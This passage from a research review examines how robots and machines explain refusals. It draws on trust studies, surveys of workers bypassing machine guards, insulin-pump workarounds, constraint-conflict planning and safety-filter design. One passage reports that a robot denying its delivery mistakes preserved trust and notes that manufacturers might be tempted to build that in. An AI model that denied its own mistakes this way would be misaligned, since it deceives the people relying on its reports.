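This is awkward for the second view, because fewer than half the comments approved of a repair with a vague reason, which is close to what that view recommends. But the robot in these stories acted without asking, whereas an offer would have let the owner say no. In one story, the robot could not take the dogs for a walk, so it let them into the yard through the back door. Most participants (65%) considered this repair inappropriate, mainly because of the risk to the dogs and the house.

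The interview results are similar. Eight of the 24 people considered stories with a safety risk, and five of those eight wanted the robot to avoid making repairs of its own. Seven wanted a detailed explanation of the conflict and the proposed repair so they could decide what to do next. The group is small, but its answers are a reason not to assume that people facing a hazard mainly want a quick substitute.

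*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), which studies failures rather than refusals, also combines reasons with remedies. After a failed delivery, a long explanation was the message most likely to restore trust, but it also told people what the robot was doing to fix the problem. Denying the mistake was better at preserving trust that was already high, because it shifted the blame elsewhere. A manufacturer that cared only about trust scores might be tempted to make its robots deny their mistakes.

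### When a true reason is bad advice

Offering an alternative can keep a supervisor from fixing one problem only to run into another, a benefit that none of these ratings measured. Suppose the robot correctly reports that the crate is too heavy, and the supervisor spends five minutes taking out 9 kg. The robot then refuses again because the aisle is too narrow. If the robot had instead checked both constraints and then offered the dolly, the supervisor would have saved the five minutes.

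*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) evaluates this kind of failure in explanations that language models write for denied access requests. It scores separately whether the stated reasons are true and whether the request would succeed if the person changed only the facts named. One version of the instructions tells the model to name every rule or missing permission behind the denial. For a robot, the equivalent would be to report every constraint that currently blocks the lift. This makes the message longer, but it spares the supervisor from fixing one constraint and then being refused because of another.

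### Empathic and constructive refusals

Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to rate robots in ten short written scenarios. Every scenario contained a clearly risky request. For each one, participants saw the robot respond in one of three ways, assigned at random, and rated it on 7-point scales. Mean trust was:

- 2.84 when the robot complied despite the risk.
- 6.11 when it gave an empathic refusal, which expressed concern about harm to people.
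- 6.20 when it gave a constructive refusal, which offered a safer alternative.

Trust ratings differed greatly between obeying a dangerous order and refusing it, but by only 0.09 points between the constructive and empathic refusals. That difference is too small to show that offering an alternative builds more trust than expressing concern. People did judge the constructive refusals safest and the empathic ones most empathic.

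Every robot that refused gave some kind of reason. Even in the constructive reply, the robot first says that it cannot lift the crate safely. So the ratings can't show what a reason adds to a bare refusal, or what an alternative adds to a reason. To measure these effects, an experiment would need four replies: a bare refusal, one with only the constraint, one with only an alternative, and one with both.

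Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulator, the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, might seem to fill the gap, because its robots can refuse with or without an explanation. But the simulator calculates trust after each step roughly like this:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + bonus for a safe outcome − penalty for a violation + bonus for an explanation

Here λ is the rate at which trust fades. Suppose, with invented figures, that old trust is 0.60, λ is 0.1 and the bonus for an explanation is 0.05. Leaving the other terms aside, trust falls to 0.54 after a plain refusal and to 0.59 after an explained one. The difference is the bonus the designers added, and it would be the same if the explanation were false. The robot's training reward contains another bonus for explaining. Kuzmenko and Shvai estimated the trust terms from the ratings, but every rated refusal came with a reason, so they could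 not separate the effect of explaining from that of refusing.

When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed a simulated robot's options to ask for clarification or propose an alternative, the share of risky commands that led to a violation because the robot complied rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. The robot's score for refusing at the right times (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.81 to 0.46. Average trust fell only from 0.94 to 0.90. So having an option besides obeying and refusing may help a robot decide well, regardless of how it affects the person's feelings. But they removed both options together, and asking for clarification makes the simulated robot's risk estimates more accurate, so that option alone might account for the gain.

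### Tact

Some resistance may come from how a refusal treats the person. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that the bluntness of a robot's refusal should match the seriousness of the request. They measure bluntness by "face threat", a linguistics term for how much a remark damages someone's public image or restricts their freedom to act.

In one experiment, 58 people watched videos of a robot teaching two humans to play Battleship. One player leaves the room, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot answers with a polite question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or with a rebuke that calls the request wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

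The rebuke seemed much too harsh for the hint, and this was the only combination that clearly made people like the robot less. The polite question seemed too mild for the wallet, although the evidence was weaker. Briggs and colleagues conclude that a robot in doubt should probably err on the gentle side, at least if it is to be liked. In a follow-up with 118 people, however, men liked a male-presenting robot more after it refused strongly and liked a female-presenting one less. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) also starts from the premise that people expect a robot's response to be proportionate.

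All the replies in the tact experiment pointed to what was wrong with the request and differed in how much they blamed the person, so the experiment doesn't favour a short refusal over an exact one. "This crate weighs 34 kg and my limit is 25" is exact without accusing anyone, while "You shouldn't have asked me to lift that" is vaguer and ruder. A gentle question is also risky when the request is dangerous, because the person may take it as a request for confirmation and answer yes.

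### From chat to physical action

Flat refusals probably work poorly for physical machines, as they do for language models. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. In REX, the robot that did nothing and explained nothing fared about as badly. Both responses left the person without a next step.

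The relative value of reasons and alternatives may not carry over from chatbots to robots, because the two refuse for different reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified 3,200 replies by 16 language models to 200 harmful requests. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited the model's rules and only 1% cited an inability. A robot that declines to lift a crate, or waits for a bystander to leave, usually does so because of a physical limit or a temporary condition. A supervisor who knows the reason can change the crate, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime can do little with the reason except drop the request or disguise it.

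Li and colleagues also distinguish offering an alternative from carrying one out. The models offered other help or a change of topic in 55% of refusals and provided something substantive in 39%. Providing a substitute unasked does little harm in chat, since the user can ignore a paragraph. But a robot that fetches a dolly unasked may block the aisle, and the robot in REX let the dogs out. A physical machine should therefore usually offer first and wait for an answer, which makes its refusal a little longer than a chatbot's.

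Robots that use language models to word their refusals could also adopt the models' tone. OpenAI and Anthropic models apologised in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024 but in only 0 to 4% in early 2026, and models in general often criticise the request. Li and colleagues did not measure how users react to this, and they tested only harmful requests. But a supervisor who has misjudged the weight of a crate has done nothing wrong, and a robot that lectures them about it would be hard to work with.

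## The case that bypassing depends on what people gain, not on what they are told

Researchers who study factory machines tend to doubt that a better-worded refusal would stop people from bypassing it. An operator who opens the door of a milling machine usually knows why the machine stops. If the closed door hides the cutting tool or makes every blockage take longer to clear, the operator has a reason to disable the door switch, and a clearer message doesn't remove that reason. Otto (2019), in *Checklist*, a guide for companies that run machines, says categorically that people defeat a protective device only when it obstructs their work. Otto works at IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, and IFA has produced much of the evidence.

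### How common bypassing is

In 2006 HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published a large study of bypassing in metalworking. Researchers gave a short questionnaire to 940 people, about two thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were out of action, which Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, divide into 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. During visits to firms, inspectors also documented 202 bypasses that they noticed or that staff pointed out, and questioned operators about them where they could.

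IFA ran a newer survey between late 2019 and summer 2022. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published by HVBG's successor, DGUV, gives the answers of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and only for particular tasks on 17.2%.

The fall from 37% to 27% doesn't establish progress, because the older figure is a share of protective devices and the newer one is a share of machines. A DGUV press text on the older study probably added to the confusion by writing "machines" where the study itself has "devices". The older study also covered only metalworking, whereas IFA opened the newer survey to every industry (Otto 2022, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*).

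For wood and metal firms alone, the newer estimate is 39.6% of machines. Suppose every machine has four guards. If people disable one guard on each affected machine, about 10% of all guards are disabled, and if they disable all four, about 40% are. So the newer figure is compatible with a steep fall since 2006 or with a slight rise. Better evidence of a decline is that 57.3% of respondents to the newer survey thought fewer machines were affected than ten years earlier, while 18.5% thought more were. But these are impressions from people whose job is often to prevent bypassing. Nobody has counted the affected machines directly, and HVBG, which considered inspecting every firm, decided that visiting some 133,000 of them would paralyse the inspectorates for years.

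The injury figure is weaker still. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French news item about the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassed safeguards, some of them fatal. IFA asked respondents whether such an accident had ever happened in the companies they worked for, and 25.7% said yes. An annual total cannot be worked out from those answers alone, so the 10,000 must come from a further calculation, which EUROGIP does not explain.

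### What operators gained

HVBG's inspectors asked operators in an open question what the bypass did for them. About a quarter mentioned faster work or higher output, and a similar share mentioned a better view of the process. Around 8% said they could clear faults more efficiently, and 7% said they could set up the machine faster. More than 9% said the work was impossible without the bypass.

The design of some machines left operators little choice but to bypass a device. Of the machines on which people had bypassed one for automatic running or for set-up, 30 to 40% had no safe way to do the job with the device in place. A message naming the open guard would have been accurate on those machines, but it would not have helped the operator.

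The newer survey supports the same conclusion. Asked which tasks most often lead to bypassing, 63.3% of respondents chose troubleshooting and fault clearance, 52.1% set-up and 51.1% repair. All three often require someone to stand close to the machine and watch it move. In the same survey, 45.4% said that people defeat movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for light barriers and similar devices. DGUV attributes this gap to light barriers hindering work less. According to HVBG, light barriers are also harder to defeat with simple means, so the gap may partly reflect the effort required.

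Another influence is what happens to people who get caught. Just over half of the newer respondents said that a superior had known of a bypass in their company. DGUV treats these as companies that tolerate bypassing, at least sometimes, and compares them with companies that do not:

| | Bypassing tolerated | Not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a bypassed safeguard | 33.0% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanent bypass | 10.9% | 5.7% |
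| Respondents reporting an accident from bypassing | 36.8% | 17.9% |

Managers who ignore bypassing probably do encourage it, but the table can't establish this. Managers have more chances to notice bypassing where it is common. Company size also complicates the comparison, since small firms had both more bypassed machines and more managers who knew.

### Did the operators understand the danger?

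Poor understanding is not among the main reasons operators gave for bypassing. But the inspectors had asked what the bypass was good for, and few people would answer that with "I didn't realise it was dangerous". Other parts of the HVBG study suggest that many operators didn't realise the danger.

Inspectors and safety specialists rated the danger from the bypasses at 4.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while operators rated it at 2.53. More than 80% of operators did not feel unsafe at the machine, and nearly a third regarded the device as harassment and thought the machine needed no protection. Almost 90% knew they were working on a bypassed machine. So they knew which constraint they had removed but underestimated the harm it prevented.

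These operators learn nothing new from a refusal that names the constraint ("guard open"). They might learn something from one that described the hazard ("the blade keeps turning for eight seconds"), although their experience could lead them to discount it. HVBG's psychologists attribute the low ratings to habit, because people who reach past a disabled guard a thousand times without injury conclude that nothing ever happens.

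Otto's "only" is therefore too strong. People need some gain to bypass a safeguard, but whether the gain seems worth it depends on how dangerous they think the bypass is, and information can affect that. DGUV itself calls ignorance of hazards a major factor in unsafe behaviour and recommends instruction as the remedy. When HVBG's inspectors asked what companies should do to prevent bypassing, training made up about 20% of the answers. In the newer survey, 43.8% of safety professionals thought that raising the subject more often in safety instruction would help, compared with 66.9% for a clear commitment by management and 72.4% for more intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part.

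None of this research, which covered ordinary machines, varied the message or compared bypassing on machines that gave a reason with bypassing on machines that gave none. The German evidence shows that gains are a strong motive, but it can't rule out an effect of wording.

### Half an hour a shift

The time an operator gains by bypassing a guard can outweigh a message from the machine. Suppose a packing machine jams 60 times in an eight-hour shift, and its guard adds 30 seconds to each clearance because the operator has to wait for the lock, open the door and restart the program. The operator loses 60 × 30 = 1,800 seconds, or half an hour, each shift.

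If the machine also displays a reason that takes two seconds to read, the operator loses two minutes on top of the 30. A guard that unlocks faster and adds only five seconds per jam would save 25 minutes. Fixing the feed so that the machine jams half as often would save 15 minutes without changing the guard.

Suppose that reaching past the disabled guard injures someone once in 100,000 clearances. Over 220 shifts a year, the operator clears 13,200 jams, saves 110 hours and has about a 12% chance of injury. Most operators would finish the year unhurt and feel vindicated. Over ten years the chance rises to about 73%. HVBG recommends this kind of projection over a working life for safety training because the risk at any single clearance is too small for anyone to notice, which also makes a message at each stop a poor way to teach it.

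A supervisor will probably put up with spending ten minutes fetching a dolly if the warehouse robot turns down one 34 kg crate a week. But if it turns down 20 crates a shift, somebody will start looking for a permanent way around the limit, however clearly the robot explains it.

### IFA's incentive assessment

IFA turned the idea into a procedure that a designer, buyer or operating company can use before anybody bypasses anything. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) sets it out as a table, with one row for each task. The procedure considers each protective device separately:

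1. List every task that the device affects during the machine's life, including set-up, fault clearance and cleaning.
2. Ask a person who knows the machine whether the operating mode is permitted for the task. If it isn't, the incentive is "high".
3. Ask whether anyone can do the task without a bypass. If nobody can, the incentive is again "high".
4. Otherwise, imagine that the device is absent and score each possible gain as 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (clear).
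5. Call the incentive "low" if every score is 0 and "present" if there is at least one plus.
6. Give the device the worst result that any of its tasks received.

The possible gains are practical. Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, lists eleven for a similar exercise, including speed, precision, visibility, less physical effort and fewer interruptions.

Averaging across tasks is not allowed in the last step because a bypass made for a rare cleaning job can leave everyday production unprotected. In HVBG's sample, people who had bypassed a device for a special task left it bypassed during automatic running in 69% of cases.

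A "high" result means the machine is unsafe and needs changes. "Present" means somebody should look into it. On the packing machine, clearing a jam is permitted and possible with the guard in place, but a bypass would save half an hour, so the incentive is "present". It would still be "present" if the bypass saved only five minutes, because one plus is enough. The procedure is better at finding problems than at measuring them. DGUV acknowledges that a "present" result can't predict whether anyone will bypass the device, because that also depends on how much the obstruction annoys people and what the company tolerates.

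The procedure is now part of ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks for guards, and DGUV's *MaSeM* offers it as a free web application. It has no step for assessing whether operators understand the device. The procedure assumes that gains drive bypassing, so its results can't be used to test that idea.

### A longer list of motives

A tool modelled on the standard comes closer to a test because its designers added motives unrelated to convenience. It lists 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards, covering ergonomics, productivity, behaviour, the machine and the company's climate. These include not knowing about the hazard and not knowing that the safeguard is required. In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards on Industrial Machines*, five safety practitioners at four companies applied the tool to 18 machines and 37 activities.

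Workers were already bypassing the safeguard in 20 of the combinations of task and safeguard that the practitioners assessed. The table shows how often the practitioners named some of the incentives in those cases.

| Incentive | Cases (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Bypassing is convenient and makes the work easier | 18 |
| The task requires removing the safeguard | 17 |
| Bypassing is a habit | 11 |
| Managers order, tolerate, encourage or ignore it | 11 |
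| Workers underestimate or overlook the risk | 9 |
| Workers lack knowledge of the hazard or its consequences | 7 |
| Workers do not know that a safeguard is required | 1 |

This supports the German findings. Convenience and necessity were almost universal, ignorance of the danger was fairly common, and ignorance of the rule was rare. A machine that states its rule addresses ignorance of the rule. The sample is small, though, and the practitioners were judging other people's motives. Eight of the 20 cases came from a single paper mill, where practically every entry listed the same two incentives.

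The tool is less convincing as a forecast. It rates the probability of bypassing as "high" or "significant" only where workers already bypass the safeguard, so those ratings partly restate what the practitioner has just observed. All four companies called the probability levels accurate, but one did not think the tool was suitable for estimating probability, and another did not find it useful for identifying incentives.

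### The car that would not start

In the United States, most cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that prevented them from starting until the people in the front seats fastened their belts. Drivers didn't need a message to know what was stopping the car or why. Many people disabled or tricked the system anyway. It also stopped drivers who had done nothing wrong, because it could count a dog or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat as an unbelted passenger. Congress abolished the interlock requirement in October 1974.

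In roadside counts that Leon Robertson published in 1975, roughly six in ten drivers of interlock cars wore belts, compared with fewer than three in ten in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light. The interlock therefore changed behaviour more than a reminder did, even though a large minority got round it. Everyone already knew the reason for the interlock, so the episode shows that knowing the reason is not enough to make people accept a refusal. It can't show what happens when people learn a reason they hadn't known.

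### Workarounds that use the rule

To bypass a guard or seat belt, a person only has to notice that the machine stops when the door opens or the belt comes off. Many newer machines are harder to work out. If getting round a refusal depends on knowing how the machine decides, an explanation might teach people something they can use.

Insulin pumps are the clearest case. An automated insulin delivery system adjusts the dose using readings from a glucose sensor, but its user must still enter the carbohydrates in each meal. The system also limits how much insulin it will give automatically. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that these limits can leave people with too little insulin when they need unusually large amounts, for example during an illness or before a menstrual period.

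Some users respond by announcing food that they have not eaten. In interviews for *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, women who used open-source systems called these entries "fake carbs". One, a 46-year-old in Germany, described changing her settings first. When that did not work, she added the false entries, and the system reacted "a little more aggressively". (This sits on the border between a bypass and a workaround: she deceived the software, but left its limits in place.)

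She had the same motive as the machine operators, since the limit kept her from a result she needed. She also understood the algorithm well enough to know that it would respond to carbohydrates, and roughly how.

It is unclear how many people do this. In *Does minimed 780GTM insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?*, Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues (2024) followed 29 children and young people in Turkey who switched to an automated pump. Before the switch, the carbohydrates they announced matched their food diaries. Three months later they announced 221 g a day but recorded eating 185 g, and at six months they announced 230 g and recorded 184 g, a surplus of about 25%. False entries would produce this pattern, but so would forgetting to write down snacks or overestimating portions. The averages also don't show whether a few people invented whole meals or many rounded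 up.

Hospital nurses sometimes work around barcode checks even though they know the rule. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, and the system confirms that they match. Ross Koppel and colleagues, in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), studied five hospitals and identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. The causes included smudged or missing barcodes, damaged wristbands, faulty scanners, flat batteries, unreliable wireless connections and emergencies. Nurses knew they had to scan and why, but often they could not get the scan to work and had a patient waiting.

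In such cases an exact reason is more useful to whoever maintains the system than to the nurse. If "wristband unreadable" is logged 40 times in a week on one ward, the hospital knows to buy better wristbands, whereas "scan failed" could equally mean a flat battery.

### Does naming the constraint make things worse?

Naming the constraint probably makes little difference to how often operators bypass ordinary guards. Regular operators already know what stops the machine, and the message doesn't change their reasons for getting around it. A production line with a dozen doors is a partial exception, because "Door 7 open" saves the operator a search, whether they want to close the door or disable its switch.

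A message can do more good if it points to a permitted way of doing the job. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, says that people occasionally bypass a safeguard because they know no other solution, and that competent advice from the manufacturer considerably reduces the incentive. On a machine with a slow mode for set-up, "Door open. Use set-up mode to run slowly with the door open" could prevent some bypasses. Most of the benefit would come from the second sentence, which supports the case for offering an alternative in refusals, but the machine must first be built with one.

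The risk is greater for workarounds that require knowing the rule, especially when the machine relies on information people give it. A pump that displayed exactly how much more insulin it would give for each extra gram of carbohydrate would show users how to get more by entering false amounts. A less detailed message, such as "automatic insulin limit reached", would explain why their glucose was staying high without showing them which entry to falsify. Regular users may work out the rest anyway, as the woman in Germany had. A detailed message would teach occasional users the most, and they are also the least likely to foresee the harm, which for insulin can be dangerously low blood sugar.

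No study in this area has compared how many people bypass otherwise identical machines that give different messages, so these judgements are inferred from people's motives. They suggest that a designer who worries about cheating should address the unmet need before deciding how much to hide. The Cambridge insulin algorithm, for instance, lets users openly request more intensive dosing. They then have less reason to report a meal they haven't eaten, and the system's record of their meals stays accurate.

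## Whether a machine can tell which constraint stopped it

Naming the constraint helps only if the machine names the right one. If it says a crate is too heavy when the real problem is a closed aisle, the supervisor will start unpacking the crate, and "I can't do that" would have wasted less time. How well a machine can identify the constraint that stopped it depends mostly on how it arrives at the refusal.

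A machine can most easily tell what stopped it when it has a single interlock, with one switch that opens one circuit. If the switch is open, the guard is the reason. But if a manufacturer connects twelve door switches in series, the controller can detect that the circuit is broken but not at which door. To display "Door 7 open", it would need a separate signal from each switch. The problem is harder for machines that apply many constraints at once.

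### Conflicts between demands

A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal without breaking any rules. When no such sequence exists, the search by itself yields only "no plan", and finding the reason takes further computation. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, define two things to compute:

- A minimal unsolvable subset (often called a minimal unsatisfiable subset) is a set of demands that no plan can meet together, although a plan exists as soon as any one of them goes. It is a conflict with nothing irrelevant in it.
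- A minimal correction set is a set of demands whose removal makes a plan possible, when removing only some of them would not.

"Minimal" means that nothing in the set is superfluous, so one correction set may have a single member and another may have five.

In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so only those two conflict. The parent can resolve the conflict by giving up either one. Shopping isn't part of the conflict, so an explanation should leave it out.

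Conflicts and corrections have an exact relation, which is that every correction set must contain at least one demand from every conflict. This matters for the crate. Suppose that the robot's only route to the loading dock is an aisle that is closed for cleaning. There are now three demands: deliver the 34 kg crate as it stands, lift no more than 25 kg, and stay out of closed aisles. The delivery conflicts with the load limit, and it also conflicts with the closure. The supervisor can therefore give up the delivery, or deal with both the weight and the aisle. Dealing with one of them changes nothing:

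| Crate | Aisle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 34 kg | Closed | Robot refuses |
| 25 kg | Closed | Robot refuses |
| 34 kg | Open | Robot refuses |
| 25 kg | Open | Robot delivers the crate |

The second row shows the repeat refusal that follows when a robot names only the load limit. The table also shows why a common test for causes, asking whether the result would disappear without them, fails here. The weight and the closure each block the job alone, so removing either one would still leave a refusal, and the test would count neither as a cause. Fouilhé and colleagues call this situation over-determination, and suggest that a machine may do better to give several explanations when it occurs.

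Two constraints can also block a job together when neither would block it alone. Suppose the crate weighs 20 kg, the route is 120 m long, the loaded robot may travel at no more than 0.3 m/s, and the aisle will close in five minutes. The trip takes 400 seconds, but the robot has only 300. Raising the speed limit to 0.5 m/s would cut the trip to 240 seconds, and keeping the aisle open for another two minutes would also be enough. "I can't, because of the speed limit and the closing time" has the same form as "I can't, because of the load limit and the closed aisle", but the supervisor needs one fix for the slow trip and two for the heavy crate. A robot can prevent the confusion by saying whether changing either constraint would be enough or both must change.

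### Finding the conflict

One way to find a conflict is to delete demands one at a time, run the planner after each deletion, and restore a demand only if deleting it made a plan possible. The demands that remain at the end form a minimal conflict. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) includes repeated checks of this kind among its methods for explaining why a robot cannot carry out a task.

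For the crate, this procedure's answer depends on the order of the deletions. If the program keeps the delivery fixed and deletes the load limit first, the closed aisle still blocks the job, so the load limit stays out. Deleting the closure then produces a plan, so the program restores the closure and the robot reports a closed aisle. If the program deletes the closure first, the robot reports the load limit instead. Both reports are true, but a program that stops after one conflict names only the constraint it tested last. To tell the supervisor everything that needs fixing, it has to set each conflict aside and search again until a plan exists.

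A warehouse job may involve only a few conflicts, but in larger problems the number can grow exponentially with the number of demands. Fouilhé and colleagues gave participants in a user study an afternoon to plan with 19 goals, which produced 224 conflicts and 313 possible corrections. That is too many to report, so a program must choose among them, and to choose well it needs an estimate of which demands people would most readily give up.

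Raman and Kress-Gazit illustrate how a looser method can misidentify the rules behind a failure. Their robot must reach a room at the far end of a map, keep its camera on at all times, and stay out of one region whenever it senses a person. An earlier method traced the failure to the goal and the whole block of safety rules, including the camera rule, which is not part of the minimal conflict.

The planner in this example fails even when nobody is in the way, because a person could keep blocking the region forever and it accepts only tasks it can guarantee. Raman and Kress-Gazit call such a task "unrealizable", meaning that some possible behaviour of the surroundings defeats it, and reserve "unsatisfiable" for tasks that fail whatever the surroundings do. If the robot said "there is a person in the corridor" when the corridor was empty, the supervisor would look and conclude that a sensor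 had failed. An accurate message would be "people could block the only route".

### Excuses

A correction set lists demands to drop, but a supervisor usually can't waive a load limit and wouldn't want to. Knowing which facts to change is often more helpful. In 2010 Moritz Göbelbecker and colleagues gave the name "excuse" to a change in the starting situation that would make a plan possible. For the crate, an excuse is "if the crate weighed 25 kg and the aisle were open". An excuse is what this report calls a release condition, computed by a program.

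Some explanations for a refusal are useless. For example, the problem would also be solved if the crate were already at the dock. The program therefore needs data on which facts people can change and roughly how long each change would take. Removing 9 kg might take five minutes, while reopening the aisle might take until tomorrow.

Raman and Kress-Gazit also describe work by others that instead revises the rules by removing as few constraints as possible. Counting constraints is a bad guide for a physical machine, because the program would suggest dropping one rule that keeps the robot away from people rather than two about how neatly it stacks boxes. The program must not be allowed to suggest removing safety constraints.

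Other methods try to find an explanation that a particular person would understand. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, imagine a customer who asks for one taxi for herself and three friends. The service replies that this is impossible and suggests two taxis. She doesn't know that a new city rule limits each taxi to two passengers. Their program looks for the simplest description of the problem in which it is still unsolvable. It then lists the steps any solution would have to pass through and names the first one the taxi cannot reach, which here is holding three passengers.

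This gives a short, understandable reason, but it can mislead when several constraints apply. The robot has to pick up the crate before it enters the aisle, so the first unreachable step is the lift. The robot would report the weight and leave out the aisle, and the supervisor would again be in the situation described in the second row of the table.

People may also want to know why a machine chose one course over another. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people plans in three settings. About 90% of the 168 questions these people asked took the form "why A rather than B?" Seventeen questions were about why a plan left out some action, which is the closest match to asking about a refusal. To answer such a question, the program adds the person's preference as a constraint, plans again and shows the difference between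 the two plans. If a supervisor asks why the robot is taking the long way round, the robot can plan a trip through the aisle and report that the trip fails or would take longer.

These methods can be exact about the planner's model of the warehouse, but that model may differ from the warehouse itself. If a cleaner has reopened the aisle and nobody has updated the map, the robot will conclude through valid logic that a closed aisle is stopping it. The Therac-25 also gave a precise but false dose reading because its program's data no longer matched the world.

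### A filter that slows the robot down

Many machines don't plan at the moment of refusal. A common type of safety filter instead solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to decide what to do with each command. For a robot moving in a straight line, the problem is:

minimise ½ (u − u_cmd)², subject to u ≤ each speed limit

Here u_cmd is the speed that the operator commands and u is the speed that the filter sends to the motors. The filter picks the permitted speed closest to the command, so a safe command passes through unchanged. For a wall or other obstacle, the limit shrinks as the robot gets closer:

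u ≤ gain × (gap − margin)

Suppose an operator commands 0.5 m/s towards a wall 0.25 m away. The margin is 0.05 m and the gain is 1 per second, so the wall limits the speed to 1 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.20 m/s. There is also a separate limit of 0.30 m/s because people are nearby. The closest permitted speed to 0.5 is 0.20, and the wall is the binding constraint. Solving the problem again with different limits in force gives:

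| Limits in force | Speed sent to the motors |
|---|---|
| Wall and people | 0.20 m/s |
| Wall only | 0.20 m/s |
| People only | 0.30 m/s |
| Neither | 0.50 m/s |

The message "slowed by the wall" is correct, but an operator who then turns the robot away from the wall will get 0.30 m/s, not the 0.5 they asked for, and may suspect a fault. A better message would be "0.20 m/s because of the wall; 0.30 at most while people are near".

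The filter can identify the binding constraint almost for free. Solving the problem also produces a number for each limit, called a multiplier, which is zero when the limit has no effect on the answer and positive when it is holding the command back. At the solution the multipliers satisfy

u − u_cmd + λ_wall + λ_people = 0

The limit for people is slack, so λ_people = 0 and λ_wall = 0.5 − 0.20 = 0.30. (This equals the speed limit near people only by coincidence.) But a multiplier only measures the effect of relaxing a limit very slightly, so the zero for people doesn't mean that their limit would stay irrelevant once the wall was gone. To find out whether it would, the program has to solve the problem again without the wall, as in the table.

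The governing constraint also depends on the tuning. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a single parameter that sets how aggressively the filter intervenes, and the gain serves the same purpose here. With a gain of 2 per second, the wall limit would be 0.40 m/s and the limit for people nearby would govern the speed, even though nothing in the room had changed.

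Distance also affects which limit governs. At the original gain, the limit for people governs when the gap is more than 0.35 m, and the limit for the wall governs when it is less. A little sensor noise near 0.35 m could make a display that updates at every step flicker between the two reasons. There is also no clear moment of refusal. If the operator keeps pushing forward inside that distance, the permitted speed halves about every 0.7 seconds, and the robot approaches the margin without reaching it. A designer has to decide when this slowing deserves a message and how long the message should stay up.

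Sometimes the filter finds no acceptable command. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that this can happen because the motors are too weak to meet the safety limit or because the numerical solver has failed, and that general-purpose solvers make it hard to distinguish the two. If the machine can't brake hard enough to keep its distance, the operator would need to move the obstacle or run the machine more slowly next time, whereas a solver failure calls for an engineer.

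### A humanoid at the switchboard

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, November 2026) describes a filter of this type that also shows its operator what it is doing. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid, which has to work one of two neighbouring wall switches without touching the other. The switches carried no current. The filter keeps the tool on the robot's wrist at least 5 cm from the other switch and from two areas of wall.

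The optimisation is the same as in the example above, except that it chooses speeds for 14 joints under 76 limits, 48 from nearby objects and 28 from the joints. The gain is about 17.5 per second, so the filter lets the tool get much closer to an obstacle before slowing it. If the tool is at the 5 cm boundary and the operator keeps pushing inwards, the arm returns to its starting pose and waits for the operator to recalibrate and restart it.

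A panel in the headset shows the live camera image, the selected target, the nearest constrained object with the estimated gap to it, and the state of the filter. The states include following the command unchanged, correcting it because of the surroundings, limiting it because of the joints, returning and waiting. The panel also shows the number of corrections and the time since the last one. This is one of the fullest displays of a governing constraint on a working robot, but it doesn't always identify the binding limit, because the nearest object may not be the one restricting the arm, for example when the tool is sliding along a wall towards a switch.

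The operator completed 10 of 12 attempts and never actuated the wrong switch, although the procedure required a deliberate move towards it each time. Liu and colleagues measured gaps, delays and interventions. They did not measure the panel's effect on operators, for instance by comparing attempts with and without it, so the results don't show whether its information helped anyone understand or respond to a stop.

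Both failures occurred when the operator switched to the other target, and the operator blamed the arm's limited reach. In one of them, according to the records, the filter was not altering the command when the tool came closest to the target. Evidence that no constraint intervened can be as useful as the name of one that did, because it keeps people from looking for a way around a limit that isn't there.

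The arm also paused 158 times when the program had no acceptable command ready. Most pauses lasted no more than two control cycles, or about 0.04 seconds. In one that lasted 61.38 seconds, the tool had moved past the edge of the box that represented the other switch in the robot's model, and the program could no longer work out the direction that separated the two. Its geometry check rejected the situation 3,069 times in a row, and the arm stayed still until the operator requested a manual return. In another pause, which lasted 8.74 seconds, a check on the arm's next position rejected every step the program tried.

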